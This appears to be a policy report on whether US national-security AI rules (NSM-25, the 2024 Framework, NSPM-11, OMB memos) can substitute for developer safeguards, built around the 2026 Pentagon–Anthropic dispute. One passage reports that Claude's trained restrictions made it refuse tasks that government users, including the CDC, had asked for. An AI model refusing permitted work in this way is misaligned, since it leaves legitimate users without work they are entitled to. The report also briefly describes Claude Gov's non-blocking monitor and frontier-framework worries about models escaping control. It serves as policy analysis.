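# Government Rules on National-Security AI as a Substitute for Developer Safeguards

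## What would it mean for government rules to replace a developer's safeguards?

US military and intelligence agencies buy their most capable artificial intelligence from private companies. These products are frontier models, general-purpose systems that perform near the best available. The same model that drafts emails for an office worker can also sort intelligence reports or help plan a military operation, so someone has to decide which uses are off limits. The model's developer can set its own limits as terms of the sale, or it can leave the decision to the government, which has rules for how its agencies may use AI.

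Developer safeguards are the limits that a company places on its own model. Deference is a developer's choice to rely on the government's rules instead of its own limits on use. For a time, the main rules for national security work were NSM-25, a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, and the 2024 Framework, a companion document that listed forbidden and restricted uses. President Trump replaced NSM-25 with his own memorandum, NSPM-11, in June 2026. Between those dates, deference became the subject of a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its military work, and the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) excluded the company as a "supply chain risk".

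### The layers of a developer's safeguards

The lawsuits that followed made an unusual amount of detail public. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Claude Gov, a line of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025. Defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude through the software company Palantir since November 2024, according to the same court's earlier *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*.

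Judge Lin counts three layers of protection on the ordinary commercial Claude, some of which carry over to Claude Gov. The deepest is training. Anthropic uses alignment techniques to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, and as a result the model declines some requests. What training instils is part of the model itself, so it stays in place even on a classified network that no Anthropic employee can see.

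The monitoring layer changes most between the two versions. On the commercial model, safeguards scan for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block a request or alter an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores, so at best the monitor gives the government a log of its own use of the model.

The last layer is the usage policy, in which the customer agrees not to use the model for certain things. The Pentagon's version was already looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a machine make the decision to kill. Judge Lin calls this policy "a purely contractual limit".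 Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon does with the model.

According to evidence before Judge Lin that the government did not rebut, a Claude model is static once a customer has installed it, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving it for operations. Anthropic does not supervise those tests.

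Training is therefore the only layer of Claude Gov that works without the customer's cooperation. The monitor helps only if someone in government reads the log and acts on it. The usage policy helps if officials follow it, or if Anthropic learns of a breach and objects. A developer that replaces such a policy with government rules gives up less direct control than the word "safeguard" suggests, and mostly loses its standing to object to how officials use the model.

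A federal appeals court was more concerned about how much control Anthropic still has over Claude. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on a parallel exclusion under a different law. Anthropic had told the court that it has no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior through training in each new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In one such case, described in Judge Lin's order, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control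 and Prevention in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

The two courts differ less on the technical facts than in their rulings. Anthropic cannot control a model already in use, but it has a lot of control over the next one. A company can delete every restriction from its usage policy and still deliver a model that refuses the work, and a contract that permits the work is then of little use to a commander. A developer that intends to defer completely to the government therefore has to decide whether to train out those refusals as well.

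Large developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which apply across their products. In these frameworks, a company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, sets thresholds for them, and commits to stronger security and tighter controls once a model crosses one. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The concern is typically that a model could let a small group do what only a state could do before, or could escape its developer's control. A state could use a model against its own citizens without crossing any of these thresholds, since compiling files on millions of people depends more on scale and access to data than on a rare capability. A framework therefore adds little protection against a customer who misuses lawful power, and most of that protection comes from the usage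 policy and the model's training.

### Government rules, by how hard they are to undo

"Government rules" covers several legal instruments, some much easier to undo than others. The table lists them from hardest to easiest to undo.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses over a veto | The law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk |
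| Regulation | The agency that issued it, usually after public notice and comment | The Pentagon's procurement rule requiring a risk assessment before such an exclusion |
| Executive order | The president, by signing another | The October 2023 order on AI, which called for NSM-25 |
| Presidential memorandum | The president, by signing another | NSM-25 and NSPM-11 |
| OMB memorandum | The director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets rules for how agencies use and buy AI | M-25-21, on agencies' use of AI |
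| Department directive | The head of the department or a deputy | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems |
| Contract clause | Both parties by agreement, or the government alone by ending the contract | A developer's usage policy, or a term that overrides it |

Some of these steps are smaller than they look. A president can revoke either an executive order or a presidential memorandum with a signature. The practical difference is that orders appear in the Federal Register, while a national security memorandum can be partly or wholly secret. Regulations are normally slow to repeal because an agency must publish a proposal and answer comments, but federal administrative law exempts military functions from this. For military AI, the big drop comes right after the first row, because the executive branch can change everything below a statute by itself.

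Governments can deliberately make rules easy to change. According to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the 2024 Framework was kept separate from NSM-25 partly to make it easier to amend. The Framework also let an agency's chief AI officer waive risk management practices in writing for a particular case, on grounds including that they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Because a waiver can lift a rule in one case without repealing it, a rule's legal rank sets only an upper limit on how firmly it binds.

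A rule's legal rank also affects who can challenge a violation in court. Presidential memoranda usually end with a clause stating that they create no enforceable rights, while a statute can give a judge grounds to overturn government action. The Northern District of California set aside the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in part because Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had told every military contractor to stop doing business with the company, which the statute he relied on did not authorize him to do.

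The developer's usage policy is in the bottom row. Anthropic's two restrictions held for about two years, until the customer decided it no longer wanted them. Such limits are flimsy as law, which counts against the objection that a presidential memorandum is too flimsy to replace them.

Which rules apply also depends on whether a system is legally a national security system, meaning a government information system that serves intelligence activities or the command and control of military forces, or that is an integral part of a weapon. The statutory definition also includes systems that handle classified information, but it excludes those used for routine business functions such as payroll. Ordinary federal AI guidance, including OMB's, does not apply to national security systems. The label applies to the system, not the agency, so the Pentagon could run one model under OMB's rules in a personnel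 office and under quite different rules on an intelligence network. NSPM-11 calls for a new policy on AI in national security systems and assigns it to OMB's director and the interagency committee that oversees such systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

### Full, conditional and no deference

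Under full deference, the developer accepts an "any lawful use" term, a contract clause that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's usage policy says. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include this language in every contract through which it buys AI services. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the former National Security Agency official Vinh Nguyen asks whether the lab, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. In day-to-day operations, the executive branch's lawyers will usually decide, since a secret use rarely reaches a judge. It is also unclear which rules in the table a use must follow to be "lawful", because a use that violates a department directive may still break no law.

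Conditional deference ties the permission to specific rules named in the contract, such as a surveillance statute or Directive 3000.09, and the developer keeps some technical controls, such as running the model on its own servers or leaving its monitoring switched on. If the contract refers to a directive as it stood on the day of signing, later revisions do not loosen the developer's terms. But if it refers to the directive "as amended", the developer has agreed in advance to any changes the Pentagon makes.

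With no deference, the developer's own limits stay in force even where the law would permit the use. Companies can mix these positions. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions for the Pentagon but refused to drop two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not claim a say over operations, and wrote in February 2026 that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the two restrictions partly on the grounds that Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably. Government authority to order a use does not make a model good at it, and the developer often knows more than the customer about where a model fails.

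### Three tests for a substitute

Whether government rules can replace a developer's limits depends first on whether they cover the uses people fear. The 2026 dispute centered on mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision. A rule that bans only what is already illegal will not cover a feared use that is legal. Amodei made this point to the Pentagon about surveillance, arguing that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

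The rules must also be enforceable, which means someone other than the official who wants a forbidden use must be able to discover and stop it. That could be an inspector general, a court, a congressional committee or a chief AI officer, but on a classified network it will seldom be the developer or the press.

The rules would also have to last. Contracts run for years (Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was for two), and a developer that defers to government rules relies on whatever rules are in force over that whole period. NSM-25 lasted a little over nineteen months. One remedy is codification, or writing an executive rule into a statute so that only Congress can repeal it. Nguyen recommends this for several parts of NSPM-11.

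The same tests apply to the developer safeguards that the rules would replace. Anthropic's usage policy for Claude Gov did well on coverage because it named both feared uses, but it had almost no enforcement and lasted until the customer objected. Government rules could match that policy without being perfect, but they would have to cover the same uses.

### Timeline

- October 24, 2024: President Biden signs NSM-25, and the White House releases the 2024 Framework the same day.
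- January 9, 2026: Hegseth orders the "any lawful use" term into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- February 26 to March 4, 2026: Anthropic refuses the term, President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designates it a supply chain risk under two different laws, as recounted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
- June 5, 2026: President Trump signs NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces NSM-25, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).
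- August 27, 2026 to today: Judge Lin strikes down one designation, the D.C. Circuit upholds the other on September 25, and Anthropic asks the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, a request still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably grant it.

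## What did the October 2024 memorandum and framework forbid and require?

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) was mostly a plan for getting more AI into national security agencies. Its three goals were to keep the United States ahead in developing AI, to use AI for national security with safeguards, and to shape international rules. Many of its orders did not concern limits on use. It required the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use their legal powers to bring in foreign AI specialists. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies willing to submit models for testing before release. It also gave the National Security Agency and the Energy Department 120 days to work on classified tests of whether a model could help with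 cyberattacks or nuclear weapons.

Those tests dealt with what someone might do with a model after its release. When an agency wanted AI for its own national security work, NSM-25 left the evaluation to that agency and expressly excluded the Institute. The rest of the rules also had agencies judge themselves at nearly every step.

The limits applied to "covered agencies", meaning the 18 members of the intelligence community and any other federal agency when it used AI as a component of a national security system. The Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff who prepared the rules, was exempt. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and the Federal Election Commission were also exempt, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

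Heads of covered departments had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to issue their own guidance on managing AI risk. Several departments had to send the president a progress report within 270 days and then every year for at least five years. CSIS pointed out at the time that many of the deadlines would fall under a new president, whoever won the November election.

### Why the Framework was a separate document

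NSM-25 required a list of forbidden uses but did not contain one. The list is in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the 2024 Framework). The 2024 Framework needed approval only from the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, mainly the second-ranking officials of the main security departments. The committee could also revise it without going back to the president.

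NSM-25 limited what the deputies could change by requiring every version of the Framework to include prohibited uses, a high-impact category with minimum practices, a waiver process and an annual inventory. The deputies could rewrite the entries on the prohibited list but could not abolish the list.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thought this was good design. He told the law and policy journal Just Security in October 2024 that it would let the rules adapt as the technology changed. But this flexibility is a problem for a developer deciding whether to rely on the rules, because the deputies could have removed a ban as easily as they could have added one, without giving companies a vote.

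### The prohibited uses

The Framework barred agencies from using AI in any way that breaks domestic or international law. It also listed nine specific bans, most of them conditional.

| What agencies could not use AI to do | What narrowed the ban |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising constitutional rights such as speech, association and assembly | It applied only if the exercise of those rights was the sole basis |
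| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | It applied only if this was unlawful |
| Disadvantage someone over ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | It applied only if this was unlawful |
| Detect, measure or infer a person's emotions from data about them | Agencies could do so for a "lawful and justified reason", such as supporting the health of consenting government staff |
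| Infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or political identity from biometric data, such as a face or a voice | It applied only if the agency relied on biometric data alone |
| Estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike | Agencies could do so with rigorous testing and with oversight by trained staff |
| Make the final decision on someone's immigration status, asylum claim or entry to the country | AI could still inform a decision that a person made |
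| Circulate intelligence reports based on AI output alone | Agencies could do so with a clear warning to the reader |
| Remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | No stated exception |

The nuclear ban required a person in the loop at each action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, so it covered the warning and advice that come before an order as well as the launch that follows. Within that limit, AI could still sort radar data or draft options for nuclear command. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that Presidents Biden and Xi renewed their commitment to the same principle in Lima on November 16, 2024.

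All nine bans forbade agencies to use AI "with the intent or purpose to" do certain things, so the official's aim mattered more than the result. If skewed data led a watchlisting tool to flag one ethnic group far more often than others, the ban on discrimination would not apply unless someone had intended that. The Framework dealt with accidental bias elsewhere, through checks that a chief AI officer could waive. Even the nuclear ban had this weakness, because an agency could keep an officer at the console who had learned to approve whatever the machine recommended, without anyone intending to remove the human.

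The word "solely" leaves a bigger gap. An agency could not track a woman solely because she spoke at a rally, but the ban would not apply if an analyst also cited her past travel to a country of interest. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made this objection to Just Security. Toomey said that officials at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long got around similar rules by citing some further reason, however vague.

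A ban on "unlawfully" suppressing speech forbids nothing that the law did not already forbid. A program manager can still use the restatement to see what to check, and a whistleblower can cite it.

The bans without "solely" or "unlawfully" went further than existing law. Federal law had no general rule against emotion detection or against AI making final asylum decisions. The entries on casualty estimates and AI-written intelligence also added requirements, although they worked more like operating conditions than bans.

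### High-impact uses and uses affecting federal staff

A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against that definition. The White House also listed activities that it presumed to be high-impact whenever AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome:

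- tracking or identifying people in real time, from biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action;
- classifying someone as a terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat, where this could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or rights;
- determining someone's immigration status, asylum claim or entry to the country;
- activities on a list in OMB's memorandum M-24-10, the civilian counterpart to the Framework, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration;
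- handling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and systems that could unintentionally become weapons;
- running malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, where the code could behave unexpectedly, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure;
- producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

Asylum claims and intelligence reports appear on both the list of prohibited uses and the list of high-impact uses. AI could not make the final decision on an asylum claim, but it could recommend one for an officer to sign, which counted as a high-impact use. AI could write an intelligence report alone only if the report carried a warning, and this was also a high-impact use. In both cases, whether the use was prohibited depended on how much the human added, which is hard for outsiders to see.

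Autonomous weapons were on neither list. The Framework left them to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy.

The Framework put uses that affect federal personnel in a separate category with a lower threshold. A use fell into this category if the AI's output was "a significant basis" for a decision with a serious effect on a service member, a civilian employee or someone with a job offer. The examples were hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal, and assessments of job performance or of physical and mental health. Department heads could add categories to any of the lists, but the Framework gave them no power to remove one.

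### The minimum practices, step by step

Agencies had to follow a set of minimum practices for every high-impact use of AI, new or existing, starting within 180 days. The first was a written risk and impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, its expected benefit, the ways it might fail, and why it suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency "should not" use the system. The assessment was compulsory, but "should" is weaker than "shall", the word the Framework used for the prohibited uses.

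The assessment also had to cover the quality of the data behind the system. This is difficult for a frontier model because the customer seldom sees the training data. In that case the agency had to get enough descriptive information from the vendor and record, as far as practicable, where the data came from, whether it was reliable and how the agency would measure errors. Supplying that information was one of the few tasks the rules gave developers.

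Agencies next had to test the system under realistic conditions, preferably ending in a limited pilot. An "independent" evaluator, meaning someone outside the development team, had to assess the system for its intended purpose and make the results available to the agency's AI governance board, a committee of senior officials. This evaluation was required only "to the extent practicable". The evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer, and could report to the same boss as the people who wanted to use the system.

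Before use, the agency also had to check for harmful bias, including large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. It had to train operators on the system's limits and likely failures, and to guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. For human oversight, it had to make particular people accountable for decisions based on AI and have a way to refer hard cases to senior leaders. The Framework did not specify how long a person must look at an output, or what information they need, for their review to count.

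Once the system was running, the agency had to keep monitoring and testing it, hold periodic human reviews, and deal with new risks. It also had to give operators a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. Every year the agency had to compile an inventory of its high-impact uses, with the purpose, benefits and risks of each, and send it to the president's national security adviser. Privacy and civil liberties officers had to report to the head of the agency at least once a year, with as much as possible made public.

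The Framework required agencies to tell federal staff when AI had informed an adverse decision about them, such as a denied promotion, to consult the workforce where appropriate, and to offer a human appeal where practicable. It gave no equivalent protections to members of the public, such as a traveler searched repeatedly at the airport after an AI system helped put them on a watchlist.

### Waivers, secrecy and the courts

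Before waiving a minimum practice, a chief AI officer had to consult the agency's privacy and civil liberties officers or other relevant officials. The AI officer also had to find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would unacceptably impede critical operations, or would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The second ground is by far the broadest, because almost any safeguard slows an operation and the agency decides how much delay is acceptable.

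Only the chief AI officer could grant a waiver, and the officer could not delegate that power. A waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it any number of times. The officer had to report it to agency leadership immediately, and to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. CSIS thought the waiver power alone considerably raised the standing of chief AI officers. Waivers covered only the minimum practices, so they could not permit a prohibited use.

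The public would have learned very little about the waivers. The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads had to publish the total number of waivers each year and how many were still active. Details went into the reports that privacy officers file under a 2007 law, as far as secrecy allowed. Those reports go to congressional committees, so Congress had at least an indirect way of finding out. The developer of a system covered by a waiver had no right to know about the waiver.

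Large parts of the rules could also be secret. NSM-25 had a classified annex. Each department's guidance, its additions to the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses, and its oversight reports could have one too. The inventory went to the White House and did not have to be published. A company that wanted to know exactly which rules governed its model might have needed cleared staff and the government's permission to read them.

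An injured person also could not sue to enforce the rules, because both documents contain the standard clause ruling that out. Someone whom an agency tracked unlawfully could still sue under the Constitution or a statute if they learned of the tracking, but they could not win by showing that the agency had skipped its tests or granted a waiver on weak grounds.

### One use from start to finish

Suppose a federal law enforcement agency wants to follow a man through an American airport by running live camera footage through face recognition software. The software is on a classified intelligence network, which makes it part of a national security system, so the Framework applies.

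The agency first decides for itself whether the use is on the prohibited list. If it picked the man only because of his political speeches, the use is forbidden and no official can waive the ban. If it picked him because an informant linked him to a bomb plot, or because of his speeches plus a weak tip, the list does not forbid the use.

The first entry on the high-impact list covers tracking a person in real time by face alone, with an arrest in mind. If the agency adds location data from the man's phone, that entry stops applying because the tracking no longer relies solely on biometrics. Another entry would probably still cover the use, because OMB's list includes face recognition, as Patel noted in Just Security, and the Framework adopted that list for activity inside the United States. If the agency used the same mix of data to follow a foreigner through a foreign city, simply to gather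 intelligence, it might have only the general definition to decide whether the use is high-impact.

At the airport, the agency has to follow the minimum practices. It writes down why software would do better than a surveillance team and asks the vendor what kinds of faces the system was trained on. It tests the software on the airport's own cameras, with the usual lighting and crowds, and compares error rates across demographic groups. Someone outside the project reviews the results. The agency trains the operators and names an officer to confirm any match before anyone stops the man. If the risks are significant, senior leaders must approve the use through a process the agency designs. The Framework does not require approval from anyone outside the agency, though another law might require a warrant from a court.

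Now suppose the man lands tomorrow and testing would take six weeks. The chief AI officer consults the privacy officer, writes that the delay would unacceptably impede a critical operation, and waives the testing requirement. The agency's leaders learn of the waiver immediately, and the national security adviser within three days. The waiver can stay in force for a year, long after the emergency has passed, unless the officer revokes it or a change in circumstances requires a new review. The case appears in the published figures only as one more waiver. If the software identifies the wrong man, the Framework does not require the agency to tell him why officers stopped him.

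### Reactions in 2024

In a July letter, available from the Brennan Center (2024), civil liberties groups asked for a public process to disclose which systems the memorandum covered and how agencies used them, and for regular reports to Congress and to oversight bodies within the executive branch. The final documents gave them much less. The ACLU complained that agencies would be allowed to "police themselves", as ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise* reported. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) similarly found that oversight was mostly inside the agencies and that there were few details on what the public would see.

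Patel welcomed the checks on data quality and the inclusion of watchlisting and asylum decisions among the high-impact uses. Her main worry, she told Just Security, was that internal watchdogs would be inadequate. She said that privacy and civil rights offices at the Department of Homeland Security had weak powers and had repeatedly failed to stop abuses such as religious profiling. Toomey objected that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs from outside the agencies that run them.

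Two former White House national security officials had much the same concern. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, described national security AI as a "double black box", meaning an opaque algorithm inside a secret operation. She noted that NSM-25 required no reports to Congress, and proposed that the National Security Council lead a review of high-impact operations across agencies, with a strict standard for exemptions. Brianna Rosen, a fellow at Just Security and Oxford, objected to intelligence agencies both running the waiver process and assessing their own work. Their criticisms carry weight because they don't depend on hostility to military AI; both saw value in the documents and wanted someone outside the agency to check its decisions.

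People closer to defense mostly saw the rules as workable and even useful. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that safeguards would speed adoption. CSIS similarly argued that officials in large bureaucracies avoid new tools when they fear breaking a rule they don't know about, and that a clear list of forbidden and risky uses removes some of that fear. John Turner, a Pentagon AI policy official, said the department's process for approving autonomous weapons could incorporate the new minimum practices, according to DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House’s new rules* (2024).

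Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was more wary. He told Just Security that China would not respect American limits, and he wanted officials to keep reviewing the lists to avoid ruling out valuable uses. The two camps agreed about the facts more than their tone suggests. Civil liberties groups objected to the same discretion that made the rules tolerable to agencies.

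### What agencies did with the rules

DefenseScoop reported that within a week the Pentagon held a kickoff meeting for staff from across the department, and that Turner counted 66 separate actions to carry out from NSM-25, its classified annex and the Framework. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) said in its *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) that it was drafting department-wide guidance on the minimum practices. It also said that a statute exempted the Pentagon from the government's AI inventory reporting requirement, and that it had no waivers to report, though this referred to waivers under OMB's rules.

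Intelligence agencies produced more written policy. In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) disclosed interim guidance on buying and using foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The guidance recognized the Framework's principles, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*. On January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines signed a binding directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required the intelligence community to build the Framework's use restrictions and minimum practices into its own risk management rules. Each agency had to keep an inventory of restricted uses and audit its AI periodically.

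Under the Framework, only chief AI officers could grant waivers. Under the directive, the heads of intelligence agencies were to issue any waivers and report them within three days to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who could change that deadline and had to share the waivers with the civil liberties and privacy officer in the director's office. Someone outside the individual agency, though still inside the intelligence community, could therefore see each waiver.

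The new administration did not immediately scrap these rules. Trump's January 2025 order on AI put NSM-25 up for re-evaluation, as the Council on Foreign Relations explained, but he had not rescinded it by early April, according to WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025). The intelligence directive also stayed in place, with technical amendments to reflect Trump's orders on diversity programs and gender. The amended version still required agencies to follow NSM-25 and the Framework.

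Little is public about how agencies applied the rules between then and June 2026, when Trump rescinded NSM-25. The documents from the Pentagon and the intelligence community show officials assigning tasks and writing procedures. None describes a use that an agency rejected, changed or granted a waiver under the Framework.

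## What do the White House budget office's AI rules cover, and where do they stop?

OMB issued rules for most federal AI outside national security in March 2024, seven months before the White House released the 2024 Framework. The rules apply, for example, when a benefits office uses software to flag a suspicious claim or a border agency uses it to assess a traveler. President Trump's OMB rewrote them in April 2025 but kept much of their structure. They make more information public than the national security rules did, but they don't cover most of the work that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over.

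### From two risk categories to one

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, defined two categories of AI that needed extra care. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected a particular person's or organization's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important government services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. For each category, OMB listed 14 kinds of use that it presumed to qualify. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures an agency can carry out.

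M-24-10 was based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on returning to office. The revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. M-24-10 therefore stayed in force until April 3, 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue such guidance, so an administration can rewrite the rules but cannot lawfully leave agencies without any.

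M-25-21 has one category, high-impact AI, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights, access to services, health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The definition no longer includes the environment. The 2024 Framework used the same label but also counted risks to national security and international norms. The Framework listed intelligence reports written entirely by AI as high-impact, but such a report might not meet OMB's definition if no decision was based on it.

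The new list of high-impact uses has 15 entries, down from 28 across the two old lists. The law firm HWG warned that fewer examples would leave agencies less sure how to treat a system, and more likely to treat similar systems differently. Some of the drop comes from merging duplicates, but the new list also omits running elections, detecting emotions, deciding school admissions and recommending child custody. It keeps face recognition in public places, social media monitoring by law enforcement and risk assessments of asylum seekers. It also keeps the use of force that could seriously injure people, although most military examples would fall outside OMB's rules for other reasons. An unlisted use can still be high-impact under the general definition if someone at the agency recognizes it.

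A change in wording may matter more than the shorter list. Under M-24-10, a listed use was presumed to need safeguards if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Under M-25-21, that presumption applies only when AI is a principal basis for the decision. Suppose software ranks visa applicants by risk and an officer reads each file before deciding. Under the old wording, the presumption applied if the ranking significantly influenced officers, and only the chief AI officer could rebut it, after a documented risk assessment. Now the agency can argue that the presumption doesn't apply because the ranking is just one input, though human involvement alone does not take a use out of the high-impact category. If the presumption does apply, a lower official can rebut it by writing to the chief AI officer, who may overrule that official.

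### The minimum practices and the ways around them

The Framework uses much the same set of practices. M-24-10 applied the practices in the last five rows of this table only to rights-impacting AI.

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required, in realistic conditions | Required, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Required; agencies should not use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks | Required, with a cost analysis and the signature of the official accepting the risk |
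| Independent review | By someone not directly involved in development | By someone in the agency not involved in development |
| Human review during use | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
| Bias | Test for significant disparities between demographic groups; stop if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | Describe any data on protected groups and plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination |
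| Notice of an adverse decision | Required, with exceptions such as active investigations | No equivalent |
| Human review of an appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opting out of AI | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |

Dropping the notice requirement weakens the remaining right of appeal. Someone who is denied a benefit may be entitled to have a person review the case, but M-25-21 does not require the agency to tell them that AI contributed to the denial.

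OMB also tells agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of using a system, and encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the program's results. The manager who wants the system may therefore also be the person who accepts its risks. That manager must receive the independent reviewer's comments but does not have to follow them.

M-24-10 gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI, and OMB could extend that by up to a year for a particular use. M-25-21 gave agencies a new 365-day period, ending April 3, 2026, so an agency that had missed the first deadline got another 16 months. On paper, an agency that misses the new deadline must still safely stop using the AI.

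M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it, but the memo sets no maximum scale or duration. M-24-10 had allowed agencies to skip the practices while evaluating a product for purchase or running controlled tests, but the newer exemption can cover a pilot that handles real cases.

The chief AI officer can still grant waivers on much the same grounds as under the Framework, except that grave damage to national security is not one of them, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it, as far as the law allows, whereas the public would have seen only totals under the Framework.

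### Two exclusions, by system and by agency

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 exempts any AI that is part of a national security system. Because the exemption depends on the system, a developer cannot tell from the model alone whether OMB's rules apply.

A separate exclusion covers members of the intelligence community, which do not have to follow the minimum practices even for AI outside a national security system, though OMB encourages them to. They are also exempt from the annual public inventory of AI uses. The Pentagon must apply the practices to its ordinary business systems but need not publish an itemized inventory. M-24-10 required yearly totals for uses that agencies did not list individually, such as the Pentagon's, but M-25-21 does not.

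| Who uses the AI | Outside a national security system | Inside a national security system |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian office | Minimum practices and public inventory | Not covered |
| Pentagon | Minimum practices, no itemized inventory | Not covered |
| Member of the intelligence community | Practices voluntary, no inventory | Not covered |

The Department of Homeland Security is subject to both OMB's rules and the 2024 rules on national security AI. The White House named its secretary among the officials responsible for carrying out the national security rules, but most of the department's staff do civilian work. Suppose the department buys a language model and its immigration service uses it to score the risk posed by asylum applicants. OMB's list covers that use, so if officers rely on the score, the service must test the model, assess its impact and include it in the public inventory.

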